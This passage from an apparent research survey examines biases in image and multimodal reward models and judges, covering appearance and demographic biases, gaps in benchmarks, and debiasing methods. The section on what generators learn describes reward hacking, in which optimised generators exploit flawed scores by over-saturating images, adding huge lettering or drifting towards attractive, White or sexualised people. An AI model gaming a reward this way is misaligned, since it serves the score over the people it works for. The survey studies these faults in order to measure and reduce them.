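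Newer models use the same approach with more data. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters on about 5 million votes from the Arena website. They randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images to make the model less sensitive to such features.

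### Changes that no prompt asks for

The closest counterpart to the controlled tests for text is *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Eight vision-language judges scored how well 500 generated images matched their prompts, then scored the images again after the researchers changed the brightness, contrast or framing, or overlaid text or markings. None of these changes makes an image match its prompt better.

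Scores tended to rise, but by very different amounts. One kind of added text had the most consistent effect, raising GPT-4.1's average score in each of the five image categories by 0.07 to 0.12 points, from averages between 1.17 and 2.81. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older open model, the average for pictures of animals rose from 0.83 to 1.74.

Hwang and colleagues also count how often a change raised a judge's average score for a category. For GPT-4o-mini, the most robust judge by this measure, that happened 65% of the time. But the count includes rises of any size, and a judge whose scores fluctuated at random would reach about 50%. The larger shifts are better evidence of error, particularly for added text, which supplies none of the objects the prompt asks for.

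Prompting the judge to be careful helped very little. A change in framing raised GPT-4.1-mini's average score by 10.4% with a standard prompt, 10.1% with an instruction to disregard superficial changes, and 7.4% with an instruction to reason step by step. The last figure is lower mostly because the starting score was higher under that prompt. In points, the three rises were 0.14, 0.13 and 0.13.

Preference-trained reward models also miss visible defects that the prompt doesn't mention. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had a visible defect, such as a distorted object. HPS scored the image without the defect higher in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance, and ImageReward did so in 68%. These models can therefore have both of the faults found in text reward models,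 in that they respond to irrelevant features and respond only weakly to real errors.

### When the prompt asks for an unconventional picture

A prompt that requests an unpopular style gives the reward model a clear test, because the less attractive image is the right one. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Position*, a paper on aesthetic preferences in image models. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to request features such as poor lighting, clashing colours or negative emotions. Image generators then produced one picture from each original caption and one from its rewrite. A large vision-language model, which agreed closely with human raters, decided which of the two pictures fitted the rewritten prompt better, and the reward models scored both pictures against that prompt.

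| Model | Pairs in which the better-fitting picture scored higher (%) |
|---|---|
| BLIP-L, without preference training | 96.5 |
| CLIP-L, without preference training | 91.3 |
| PickScore | 85.1 |
| ImageReward | 76.2 |
| MPS | 70.6 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1 |

The two models without preference training did best, but their high scores are weak evidence that the prompts were easy enough to understand. The paper's other statistics imply that the unconventional picture was the right answer in about nine pairs out of ten, so a program that always chose it would also have scored about 90%. The low scores are still damning, because HPSv3 usually rated the conventional picture higher when the prompt specified something else.

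In a narrower test of emotions, Guo and colleagues edited images of happy faces to look angry, fearful or sad, aiming to leave everything else unchanged. When the prompt described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching face higher in only 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95% of cases, respectively.

Guo and colleagues don't regard these results as a technical failure, because the models find images that please most people, as their makers intended. That is too generous to HPSv3, because its annotators chose images for their fit with the prompt as well as for their looks, according to *HPSv3* (2025). By that standard, a model fails if it prefers a smiling face when the prompt asks for an angry one.

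The selection of training data may contribute. HPSv3 used annotated pairs only if confidence in the annotators' shared preference exceeded 95%. This removes noise, but Guo and colleagues point out that it also discards the disagreements that would show unconventional tastes.

### Brightness, colour and composition

Reward models also score images differently when the prompt doesn't specify how the picture should look. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied inpainting, which means filling in a missing part of an image. A generator produced 16 candidates for each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst for training with direct preference optimisation.

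Shen, Yuan and colleagues reported that training with HPSv2 led to bright, detailed pictures with vivid colours, while training with PickScore led to dimmer, simpler and more muted ones. They based this on looking at examples. They did not measure brightness or colour, or change one feature at a time and score the result, so the contrast is plausible but imprecise.

Different tastes worked better for different generators. The table shows GPT-4's ratings on one of the two benchmarks. The combined version ranks candidates by their average position across the study's nine reward models.

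| Generator | Before training | Trained with HPSv2 | Trained with PickScore | Trained with the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet, which tends towards vivid images | 79.4 | 79.9 | 82.7 | 82.2 |
| FLUX.1 Fill, which tends towards plain images | 83.9 | 84.7 | 84.2 | 84.6 |

The differences for FLUX.1 Fill are small, and GPT-4 has its own preferences. Still, the pattern makes sense, since more colour can improve a dull picture and spoil a vivid one. Either reward model's preference becomes an error only when the prompt asks for the opposite, or when the model keeps rewarding more colour after a picture has plenty.

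People also disagree about such choices. When Wu, Hao and colleagues had ten people compare each set of test images, agreement was only 65% for pictures from two versions of Stable Diffusion, compared with 93% when one of the generators was much weaker. A single reward based on average taste will therefore disappoint many users in close cases. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) treats this disagreement as information and fits a separate reward to each of 631 Pick-a-Pic users.

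### The people in the picture

Attractiveness is harder to classify, because people may enjoy looking at attractive faces. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, started with 100 face images and used software to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes, one at a time. Seven models scored the resulting 16,000 images against the prompt "a photo of a face". The researchers then correlated the strength of each edit with the score.

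Of the 40 attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores of four preference models: HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). It ranked fourth for ImageReward, at 0.30. It was not among the top five for CLIP or the LAION aesthetics predictor, neither of which was trained on human choices between images.

These correlations show how consistently the score follows the edit, not how many points it adds. The "attractive" edit may also change several things, because the software learned it from people's labels on celebrity photographs. PickScore's next strongest correlations were with youth and an oval face, so the software probably doesn't fully separate these attributes. HPSv3's score still had a clear but moderate correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness on unedited photographs in two data sets, so editing defects can't be the whole explanation.

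The preference probably comes from people. Mannering and colleagues showed 47 participants sets of four faces described as AI-generated, though two in each set were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other real one, even when the instructions asked about image quality (p = 0.0018). The tendency was stronger when the instructions asked about aesthetic preference. The effect of the instructions might explain ImageReward's weaker correlation, because its annotators rated each picture's fit with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the pictures (*ImageReward*, 2023). But the models differ in other ways too.

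A preference for attractive faces is a bias if developers use the score to measure image quality, but it can be accurate if the score is meant to predict which picture people will choose.

Race and gender require a stricter standard, since neither makes a picture of a doctor better or worse. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored sets of images that differ mainly in the depicted person's race or gender. On average, HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest. The images also differ in details such as earrings, facial hair and background, as Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge, so these rankings alone don't prove that race caused the gap.

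Two other results are harder to explain by differences in image quality, because the ranking of groups changes with the prompt. VQAScore, a model that rates how well an image fits a text, ranked images of White people highest for positive descriptions but much lower for negative ones. Reward models also tended to score an image higher when the person's gender matched that of most US workers in the occupation. A better background would help an image under every prompt, so these reversals are good evidence that the models use race and gender to judge whether an image fits a prompt that mentions neither.

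### What a generator learns from these scores

When developers optimise a generator against a flawed score, the score can keep rising while people would judge the pictures to be getting worse, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, with HPS alone. Its HPS and aesthetics scores rose, but its pictures became over-saturated and matched their prompts less well. Training with an object detector as the reward instead produced simple scenes with clearly visible objects and lower aesthetics scores. Combining the two rewards was more stable, but the pictures still had unrealistic colours, duplicated limbs and distorted objects. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), generators can also lose variety, or fill pictures with gigantic lettering to satisfy a reward for legible text.

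Some prompts also allow higher scores than others, which can push a generator towards unwanted embellishment. A faithful pencil sketch may never score as highly as a lush landscape. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, argue that training every picture towards the same high target encourages the generator to exploit shortcuts on prompts that can't reach it. They also suggest tracking several reward models. When they optimised a generator for CLIP alone, its CLIP score rose by 7.3% over 400 steps while its HPS score fell by 2.8%. Such a divergence is a useful warning, but comparing reward models won't reveal a bias they all share.

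In several experiments, a generator produced pictures that went against its prompt. The experiments use ReNO, which repeatedly adjusts the generator's random starting noise to raise the picture's score, without changing the generator. Mannering and colleagues applied it with the reward model HPSv2.1 to the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". For the generator PixArt-α, average attractiveness, as predicted by a classifier on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The reward model's score also rose, which is an error whatever one thinks of a general preference for attractive faces, because the pictures had moved away from the request.

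Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO with prompts that did not mention race, starting from noise chosen to produce a person of a particular group. Of the people who were not White at the start, a classifier labelled 89% as White after optimisation with HPS, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. The classifier will make some mistakes, and part of the shift could be a return to the generator's usual output, since the starting noise was unusual. But when the researchers minimised the score instead, people from the other groups mostly kept their original classification, which suggests that the reward models drove much of the change.

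Optimising for PickScore raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The prompts described ordinary activities such as holding a phone.

The problem persists with recent generators and much more preference data. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2 on their Arena reward model alone and compared the result with the original generator. Even at its best checkpoint, the trained version won only 50.7% of comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash. For Ideogram 4, a stronger open generator, the figure was 26.6%. They found that a later version of FLUX.2, trained with additional rewards for following the prompt, still produced pictures that drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for a storybook illustration.

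Those additional rewards treat requested features differently from open ones. One checklist tests whether everything in the prompt appears in the picture. A second penalises unwanted additions, but only if a language model has classified the prompt as strict. If the prompt asks for a country road in an Impressionist style, adding flowers is a legitimate choice, so the penalty doesn't apply. With both checklists, FLUX.2 won 64.2% of comparisons with the original when the penalty applied only to strict prompts, and 60.5% when it applied to every prompt. The restricted penalty also did better with PickScore as the preference model and with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Each version was trained only once, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

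## Why do multimodal benchmarks rarely test for it?

The controlled tests of style on multimodal models, such as Lee and colleagues' padded answers and Hwang and colleagues' altered pictures, have mostly covered prompted judges. The benchmarks that developers use to rank multimodal reward models seldom include similar tests. The benchmarks' designers considered style, but they mostly tried to keep it from affecting the results instead of measuring its effect.

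### What the main benchmarks contain

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,250 pairs of answers about images, mostly from existing preference data. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) covers a wider range, with 5,211 pairs on captions, exam questions, maths, code, social bias, hateful memes and short questions about pictures. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) draws a much smaller benchmark from a collection of 120,000 human comparisons. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) has nine tasks involving text, images, video, audio and 3D objects.

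| Benchmark | Pairs | Source of the responses | What the label records | Treatment of length and style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,250 | Five existing preference data sets, plus new answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mostly which answer is correct | Reports length gaps; leaves out pairs that differ only in style |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 | Six vision-language models, plus answers and code from existing data sets | Correctness, or human preference in 654 pairs | Takes both answers from one model in knowledge and maths; reports no length gaps |
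| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | About 170 | Several large vision-language models, with some answers written or altered by people | Human rankings that weigh helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics | Gives separate scores for questions with long and short answers |
| Omni-RewardBench | 3,725 | Many models, including 14 for answers about images | Which response better meets a written criterion, with ties allowed | States a criterion for each comparison |

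None of the four multimodal benchmarks presents both right and wrong answers in both plain and elaborate styles, as RM-Bench does for text. Nor does any of them change only the style of a single response.

Judging from the percentages in published results, MM-RLHF-RewardBench has 170 pairs, 37 of them from questions with long answers. An accuracy of 75% on 37 pairs has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so a developer would learn very little from dividing those pairs further by style.

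Multimodal RewardBench 2, a successor from late 2025, has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating images, editing them, producing text mixed with images, and reasoning. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that the benchmark's accuracy measure takes both orders of each pair into account. This guards against a preference for whichever response comes first, but not against a preference for the longer one.

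*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes six multimodal benchmarks. Together they cover image quality, fit with the prompt, safety, social bias, hallucination, knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, but the survey does not mention controlled changes of style in any of them.

Some benchmarks contain part of what a style test needs. *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (2025) describes pairs of a model's wrong answer and a version that people carefully corrected. When annotators for MM-RLHF found several responses equally good, they inserted an error into one. Pairs like these can test whether a reward model notices a mistake while much of the wording stays the same. To test for style bias as well, someone would have to write each answer in more than one style.

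### BaseReward's only style test has no images

Developers tend to evaluate on existing benchmarks. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) reports results for a multimodal reward model on VL-RewardBench and the text-only RewardBench, neither of which isolates style.

In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared many ways of building a multimodal reward model, then trained a scalar one on 2.8 million preference pairs. They tested their models on three multimodal benchmarks and two text-only benchmarks. Only RM-Bench, one of the text-only benchmarks, separates style from correctness.

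They also report only the overall RM-Bench score, although they describe the easy, normal and hard accuracies it averages. In one of their experiments, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.2% overall. That score could come from a model that strongly prefers elaborate answers, or from one that ignores style but can't tell right from wrong. A developer would need to fix different things in each case.

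The same model averaged 80.2% on the multimodal benchmarks. A reward model built on InternVL3-8B scored lower on those, at 72.1%, but much higher on RM-Bench, at 69.5%. So a high multimodal score doesn't guarantee good performance when style and correctness conflict. Part of the difference must come from general skill with text, because the InternVL3 model also led on RewardBench, 84.0% to 75.8%. But its lead on RM-Bench was more than twice as large, which is at least consistent with a difference in style bias.

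Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried correcting for length by dividing each response's score by the logarithm of its length during training. Accuracy on their benchmarks did not improve, so they left the correction out. This is weak evidence about length bias. A correction raises accuracy only if the bias was causing mistakes on the test pairs, and this one is crude. Dividing by a larger number lowers a positive score but raises a negative one towards zero, so the correction favours longer responses when scores are negative.

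### Keeping style out of the results

The clearest explanation for the missing tests comes from how benchmark makers say they chose pairs. Li, Wei and colleagues wanted labels that nobody could reasonably dispute, so they discarded pairs of correct answers that differed only in style, such as verbosity, which they said "could lead to ambiguous evaluations". For the reasoning questions, they paired answers only if their word counts differed by less than 10% of the shorter answer's count.

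Yasunaga and colleagues had a similar aim. For exam and maths questions, they sampled ten answers from a single model, "to focus on correctness instead of style difference", and picked a right one and a wrong one. In the chemistry example they print, both answers open with the same sentence and continue in numbered steps.

These are good ways to test whether a reward model can recognise a correct answer. But like the normal comparisons in RM-Bench, they can't show whether it would choose a more elaborate wrong answer.

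Balancing the lengths across a whole benchmark doesn't reveal this fault either. Li, Wei and colleagues plotted the difference in word count between chosen and rejected answers and found a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. They conclude that length doesn't bias the labels. If so, a program that always picked the longer answer would score about 50%. But the two imaginary reward models below would get the same score.

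| Reward model | Accuracy when the right answer is longer (%) | Accuracy when the right answer is shorter (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores length | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Favours long answers | 90 | 40 | 65 |

The overall accuracy is calculated on the assumption that the right answer is longer in half the pairs. To tell the two models apart, a researcher has to report accuracy separately for pairs where the right answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter, as Zou and colleagues did when they measured length bias in judges. This needs no new annotation. It would warn developers about style bias, though it would not measure that bias cleanly, because longer answers also differ in content.

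A curve centred on zero can also come from mixing data sets with opposite imbalances. VL-RewardBench draws on RLHF-V, where the longer response usually wins in the training data, and on POVID, where it usually loses. Li, Wei and colleagues kept only pairs that four small models consistently misjudged, so the selected pairs may not have the same imbalances as their sources. Reporting the curve for each source would show whether opposite imbalances are cancelling out.

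Style still varies freely in other parts of Multimodal RewardBench. For captions and general requests, Yasunaga and colleagues picked two of six models at random to write the answers. In one printed example, the preferred description of some carrots is about 50% longer than the rejected one, which is reasonable because the user had asked for as much description as possible. In 300 of the coding pairs, the chosen response is the original LaTeX source of a picture and the rejected one is a model's failed attempt to reproduce it. A reward model that recognises machine-written code would have an advantage on these pairs even without using the picture.

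### A bicycle in three styles

Li, Wei and colleagues explain why they limited differences in style, as do Yasunaga and colleagues, but neither group explains why it didn't also measure style bias. One likely reason is that researchers who restyle an answer about an image may have to check it against the image again.

Imagine a photograph of a red bicycle and the question "What colour is the bicycle?" A test like RM-Bench would need six answers.

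| Style | Right answer | Wrong answer | What someone must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | The bicycle is red. | The bicycle is blue. | The colour |
| Long | The bicycle is red. It leans against a brick wall and has a wicker basket. | The bicycle is blue. It leans against a brick wall and has a wicker basket. | The colour, whether it leans against a wall, whether the wall is brick, whether there is a basket, whether the basket is wicker |
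| Long, with formatting | **Colour:** red. **Position:** leaning against a brick wall. **Accessories:** a wicker basket. | **Colour:** blue. **Position:** leaning against a brick wall. **Accessories:** a wicker basket. | Nothing beyond the long version |

The long version adds four claims. If a language model writes them and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the probability that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Nearly one in five of the long "right" answers would then contain a new mistake.

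Such mistakes would make a reward model look less biased than it is, but only if it checks the picture. Suppose the bicycle has no basket, but the long answers mention one. When both answers are long, they share that mistake, so the right answer is still better. When the right answer is short and the wrong one is long, the wrong answer has two mistakes, and a model that checks the picture can reject it more easily. When the right answer is long and the wrong one is short, each has one mistake, and the label is less certain. Hard accuracy therefore rises and easy accuracy falls, which narrows the gap between them, the usual sign of a preference for elaborate answers.

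Text benchmarks have this problem too, since extra detail about quantum mechanics can also be wrong. But a language model can check many such claims from general knowledge, whereas it has to look at the image to check a claim about the bicycle. Zhang, Yu and colleagues gave this as a reason for using human annotators. They wrote in early 2025 that models lacked the fine perception needed to compare answers about images, and that GPT-4o did much worse at this than human experts. On the difficult pairs in VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o mini chose wrongly 67.9% of the time when the error it had to catch was about whether an object was present. Current models are much stronger, so automatic checking is probably a smaller obstacle now than when these benchmarks appeared.

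Careful writing can avoid most of the extra checking. A researcher could write the long version first, have someone check it against the picture, and delete sentences to make the short version. Deletion can remove important information, but it rarely adds a claim. The researcher could then change "red" to "blue" to make the wrong answers, and remove the bold labels without changing any facts. One careful check would cover all six answers, apart from a quick look to make sure that the false colour isn't also true of the picture and that no later sentence contradicts it.

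Li, Fan and colleagues have shown that the substitution step can be quick. They made rejected captions for training by changing words for colour, number, size or position and by rearranging or mixing captions. Making about 22,000 pairs took ten seconds on one processor core. The need to recheck rewrites is therefore a good reason to keep a benchmark of long answers small, but not to leave out a test of formatting.

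### How much would it cost?

Annotation is expensive, as several benchmark makers say. Yasunaga and colleagues paid experts $250 an hour, and three people judged each example. Experts found flawed reasoning in 40% of the correct answers to exam questions, and the researchers removed the pairs containing them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues employed more than 50 annotators for two months, and a question with a long answer took over eight minutes on average. Li, Wei and colleagues relied on five graduate student volunteers, who needed about 65 seconds per pair.

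For a test with 1,000 photographs and six answers to each, one annotator would need roughly 108 hours to check all 6,000 answers at 65 seconds each, or 800 hours at eight minutes each. At $250 an hour, that would cost about $27,000 to $200,000, and three annotators would cost three times as much. If one check per photograph is enough, one annotator would cost about $4,500 to $33,000. The hourly rate is also too high for checking answers about ordinary photographs, such as one of a bicycle, because Yasunaga and colleagues set it partly to recruit experts in 30 academic subjects.

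Costs like these could deter a university group, but not a large AI company that already pays far more for preference data. None of the four research groups cites cost as a reason for omitting a style test, so its influence is an inference. The estimate suggests cost can't be the main explanation.

### Other priorities

Multimodal research has paid more attention to hallucination, which here means describing something the image doesn't show. Zhang, Yu and colleagues write that work on aligning multimodal models had mainly made progress in particular areas, such as reducing hallucination. VL-RewardBench also emphasizes hallucination, which is the subject of 749 of its 1,250 pairs. Of the 895 pairs whose errors the researchers tagged, 531 involve an object's presence or absence.

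Multimodal benchmarks reasonably start with hallucination, the fault that images introduce, but hallucination and style bias are connected because a reward model that favours informative answers gives credit for invented details. A benchmark that mixes the two can show that a reward model often accepts hallucinations, but not whether it misread the image or favoured the fuller description, and these failures would need different remedies.

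Timing may explain why the earliest multimodal benchmarks omitted such a test. RM-Bench appeared in October 2024, followed by VL-RewardBench one month later and Multimodal RewardBench in February 2025, so the developers of the two multimodal benchmarks had little time to copy RM-Bench's design. They also had few suitable models to test. Yasunaga and colleagues evaluated only prompted judges because few scalar reward models for images were publicly available. Neither explanation works as well for later benchmarks. Jin and colleagues mention RM-Bench's test of style bias in their review of text benchmarks but didn't build an equivalent for other media.

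Differences between media are probably part of the reason. Word count is an obvious measure for an answer about a photograph, but not for a 3D chair or a recording of rain. Jin and colleagues had annotators write a criterion for each comparison and then judge the responses by it, so the same pair can have different winners under different criteria. This avoids the need for a universal definition of style, but good criteria are hard to write. The researchers discarded 23% of the examples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators disagreed about which response was better.

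Answers about images are text, so researchers can lengthen them or remove their bold type just as they would in RM-Bench. The lack of a common definition therefore can't explain why benchmarks of these answers have no style test.

Omni-RewardBench could be used to test for style bias because it allows ties. If the criterion is factual accuracy and two responses make the same claims, the correct verdict is a tie, even if their formatting differs. A reward model that kept choosing the response with headings would be making a measurable error. Most benchmarks force a choice between two responses, so they can't record that a difference shouldn't matter. Li, Wei and colleagues discarded such pairs because one answer had to win.

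Reporting a single accuracy figure probably discourages style tests as well. Developers can rank reward models by one number, but a useful report needs at least two, one for recognising errors and one for ignoring style. Zhang, Yang and colleagues' summary of RM-Bench suggests that the second number can be left out even when the benchmark provides it.

A single benchmark score can hide differences between reward models. Li, Fan and colleagues trained two reward models on different parts of the same set of edited captions, and the two scored nearly the same on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench (59.7% and 60.3%). On VL-RewardBench, however, the second model scored higher than the first on hallucination pairs (78.4% to 72.0%) and lower on reasoning pairs (56.8% to 63.4%). These differences concern substance, but a single score could hide a difference in style bias in the same way.

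### One recipe, 99.8% and 18.7%

A fault that nobody tests for can still change a ranking. Li, Fan and colleagues trained small scoring layers on top of several sizes of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, without changing the model's own parameters. They trained the layers on photographs with original and altered captions. They used the same recipe for each size, except for the depth in the network at which the scoring layer reads the model's representation and some differences in the number of training pairs.

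They then tested these reward models on Multimodal RewardBench, where 508 pairs concern social bias. A typical prompt shows a photograph of a person and asks whether the person is rich or poor. The right answer is "unclear", since appearance isn't enough to tell, and the wrong answer picks either rich or poor. The reward model with 2 billion parameters got 99.8% of these pairs right, while the one with 8 billion got only 18.7%.

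A difference this large affects the overall ranking, even though the social bias pairs make up only about 11% of the 4,711 publicly available pairs.

| Reward model | All public pairs (%) | Without the social bias pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 70.8 | 67.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | 65.9 | 71.6 |

The second column is calculated from the results for each category. The smaller model leads by almost five points with the social bias pairs and trails by more than four without them. A developer who looked only at the overall score would choose the smaller model, although the larger one did better in every other category.

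Li, Fan and colleagues attribute the gap to length. They ran a simplified version of the training eight times for each model size. In these runs, the correlation between a response's score and its length was −0.57 for the small model, which tended to give higher scores to shorter responses, and +0.44 for the large one, which tended to give higher scores to longer ones. Accuracy on the social bias pairs averaged 96.7% for the small model and 56.9% for the large one. The small model again did better, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap. But the large model's average was well above its original 18.7%, so the simplified runs reproduce only part of its failure.

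The training data didn't make either preference inevitable. About two-thirds of the altered captions were the same length as the originals, and across the whole set they were about 5% shorter. If the models had learned from this imbalance, both should have favoured longer responses. Instead, similar training produced opposite preferences, which a developer could not have predicted from the data.

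Length is a plausible explanation, but the benchmark's design makes it hard to confirm. The right answer in all of these pairs is "unclear", so a reward model could get nearly all of them right or wrong depending on how highly it scores that one word. Its scores would also correlate with length if "unclear" was usually shorter, or usually longer, than the alternatives, so the correlation can't distinguish a preference for length from a preference for the word.

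The direction of the effect is also puzzling. In the example that Yasunaga and colleagues print, the right answer, "Unclear.", is longer than the wrong one, "Poor." A reward model that favours short responses should get that pair wrong, yet the small model was right almost every time. Length can explain the results only if the wrong answers are usually longer, perhaps because many of them name an occupation. Yasunaga and colleagues don't report the lengths.

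Results for other models suggest that the social bias pairs are unusually sensitive to something besides social bias. In the original tests, LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 20.1% and an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored 20.9%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 94.5%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the low scores suggest a consistent preference for the wrong answers. Yasunaga and colleagues interpret this as a willingness to make unwarranted judgements about people, and they may be right, since that is the fault they set out to measure. But a preference for any definite answer over "unclear" would produce the same low scores, even if it had nothing to do with race or gender.

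Training data can change the score almost as much. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on seven different data sets, accuracy on the social bias pairs ranged from 38.2% to 97.7%, a wider spread than in any other category. They attribute improvements in this area to the safety content of the text-only data. But the model trained on MMPR, a multimodal data set, scored highest, and one trained on a text-only set scored only 60.2%, so safety content can't be the whole explanation.

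Li, Fan and colleagues responded by leaving the social bias pairs out of their model comparison. They also left out the short questions about pictures. On the remaining five categories, the large model leads by 65.8% to 60.2%. This comparison is fairer, but a developer still wouldn't know whether length caused the failure.

A controlled test could show with little work whether the small model favours short answers or the word "unclear". Each answer would need a short version and a long one, such as "Unclear" and "It is unclear from the photograph whether this person is rich or poor", or "Poor" and "The person in the photograph is poor". The longer versions make no new claims about the picture, so nobody would have to check them against it. If the model favours short answers, its accuracy should fall sharply when the right answer is long and the wrong one is short. If it favours the word "unclear",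 its accuracy should hardly change.

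## Can training make a reward model less sensitive to style?

Training can make a reward model less sensitive to style, but this usually lowers its ordinary accuracy somewhat. The result depends on how style varies in the training pairs. If a feature such as jargon appears only in rejected responses, the model learns to give lower scores to responses that contain it. If two responses differ in style but are labeled a tie, the model learns to ignore the difference. If style never varies within a pair, the model learns nothing about it and can keep any style bias it already had.

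### Adding the unwanted style to the worse answer

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the four reward models in which they had measured preferences for length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Their method, counterfactual data augmentation, has four steps:

1. Label pairs from the models' original training data for one feature, such as jargon.
2. Keep the pairs in which neither response has the feature.
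3. Have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it.
4. Fine-tune the reward model to prefer the original chosen response to the rewritten rejected one.

They made between 500 and 1,000 new pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also added 250 examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the mix closer to natural data. The table shows the changes after fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often models favour it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
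|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

After training, the models favoured every feature less often, and average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But the models moved clearly closer to human judgement only on vagueness and jargon. On structure they probably moved away from it, because before training they had liked structured answers about as often as people did.

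The method makes this kind of overcorrection likely. For length, vagueness and flattery, the settings that Bharadwaj and colleagues list include no other fine-tuning pairs, so the response with the feature was always the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry loss then keeps falling as the penalty for the feature grows, and nothing in the data shows when the penalty is large enough. A developer therefore needs to know both which feature to target and how much people like it.

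The method can handle several features at once. Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained on 1,500 pairs covering length, jargon and vagueness. The models' preference for the longer answer fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human rate of 33.7%. Their preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. Their RewardBench score fell by about 0.9 points.

### Separating length from quality inside the model

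An earlier method, ODIN, changes the model's structure instead of its data. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) attached two scoring layers to one language model and trained the sum of their scores to predict human choices. Extra loss terms train one layer's score to correlate with length and the other's to be uncorrelated with it. Developers then discard the length layer. ODIN needs no new data, because a program can count words, but it tries to remove the whole correlation with length. If longer answers in the training data are often more complete, the remaining layer may reward completeness less.

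BiasReducer applies a related idea to seven features and changes only the scoring layer of a model that has already been through training. Liu, Miao and colleagues write the score as r = w · h + b. Here h is the list of numbers with which the model represents a response, w holds the weights of the scoring layer and b is a constant. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Train a small encoder on ordinary preference pairs so that one of its outputs tracks each feature. The features are length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. Automatic text measurements supply the training signal, along with rewrites that add or remove the feature.
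2. For each feature, find the direction C in which h tends to move as the feature increases.
3. Remove some of the score's dependence on that direction:

   new w = w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C.

4. Choose the value of λ that changes scores most while lowering accuracy on held-out ordinary pairs by no more than two points.
5. For each new data set, rank the features by their influence on the scores and combine up to four edits. This step needs responses from the data set, but no preference labels.

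A small example shows how such an edit can go wrong. Suppose h has only two numbers, one for correctness and one for length, and w is (2, 1). If length varies independently of correctness, C is (0, 1), and an edit with λ = 1 gives (2, 0), which is ideal. But if correct answers also tend to be longer, C might be (0.5, 1). The same edit then gives (1.2, −0.6), so the model gives less credit for correctness and penalises length. The score is now uncorrelated with length in the data used for the edit, but a long correct answer scores lower than it did before. Several newer reward models are also biased against long answers, though possibly for different reasons.

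Liu, Miao and colleagues compared BiasReducer with two kinds of fine-tuning. One used counterfactual pairs built around their seven features. The other followed RRM, an earlier method that makes extra preference pairs by recombining responses in the existing data. The table gives the average accuracy of five reward models, in percent.

| Method | RM-Bench hard, by pair | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
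|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 52.5 | 32.8 | 67.0 |
| Counterfactual fine-tuning | 54.5 | 37.0 | 70.5 |
| RRM-style fine-tuning | 56.7 | 37.6 | 71.6 |
| BiasReducer, up to four edits | 60.8 | 50.8 | 73.9 |

BiasReducer has the best average on all three tests, but the tests favour strong corrections. In the RM-Bench and Arena pairs, the wrong or rejected answer always has the more elaborate style, so a model that overcorrected and penalised long answers would also score better. RM-Bench's easy pairs would reveal overcorrection, but the comparison leaves them out.

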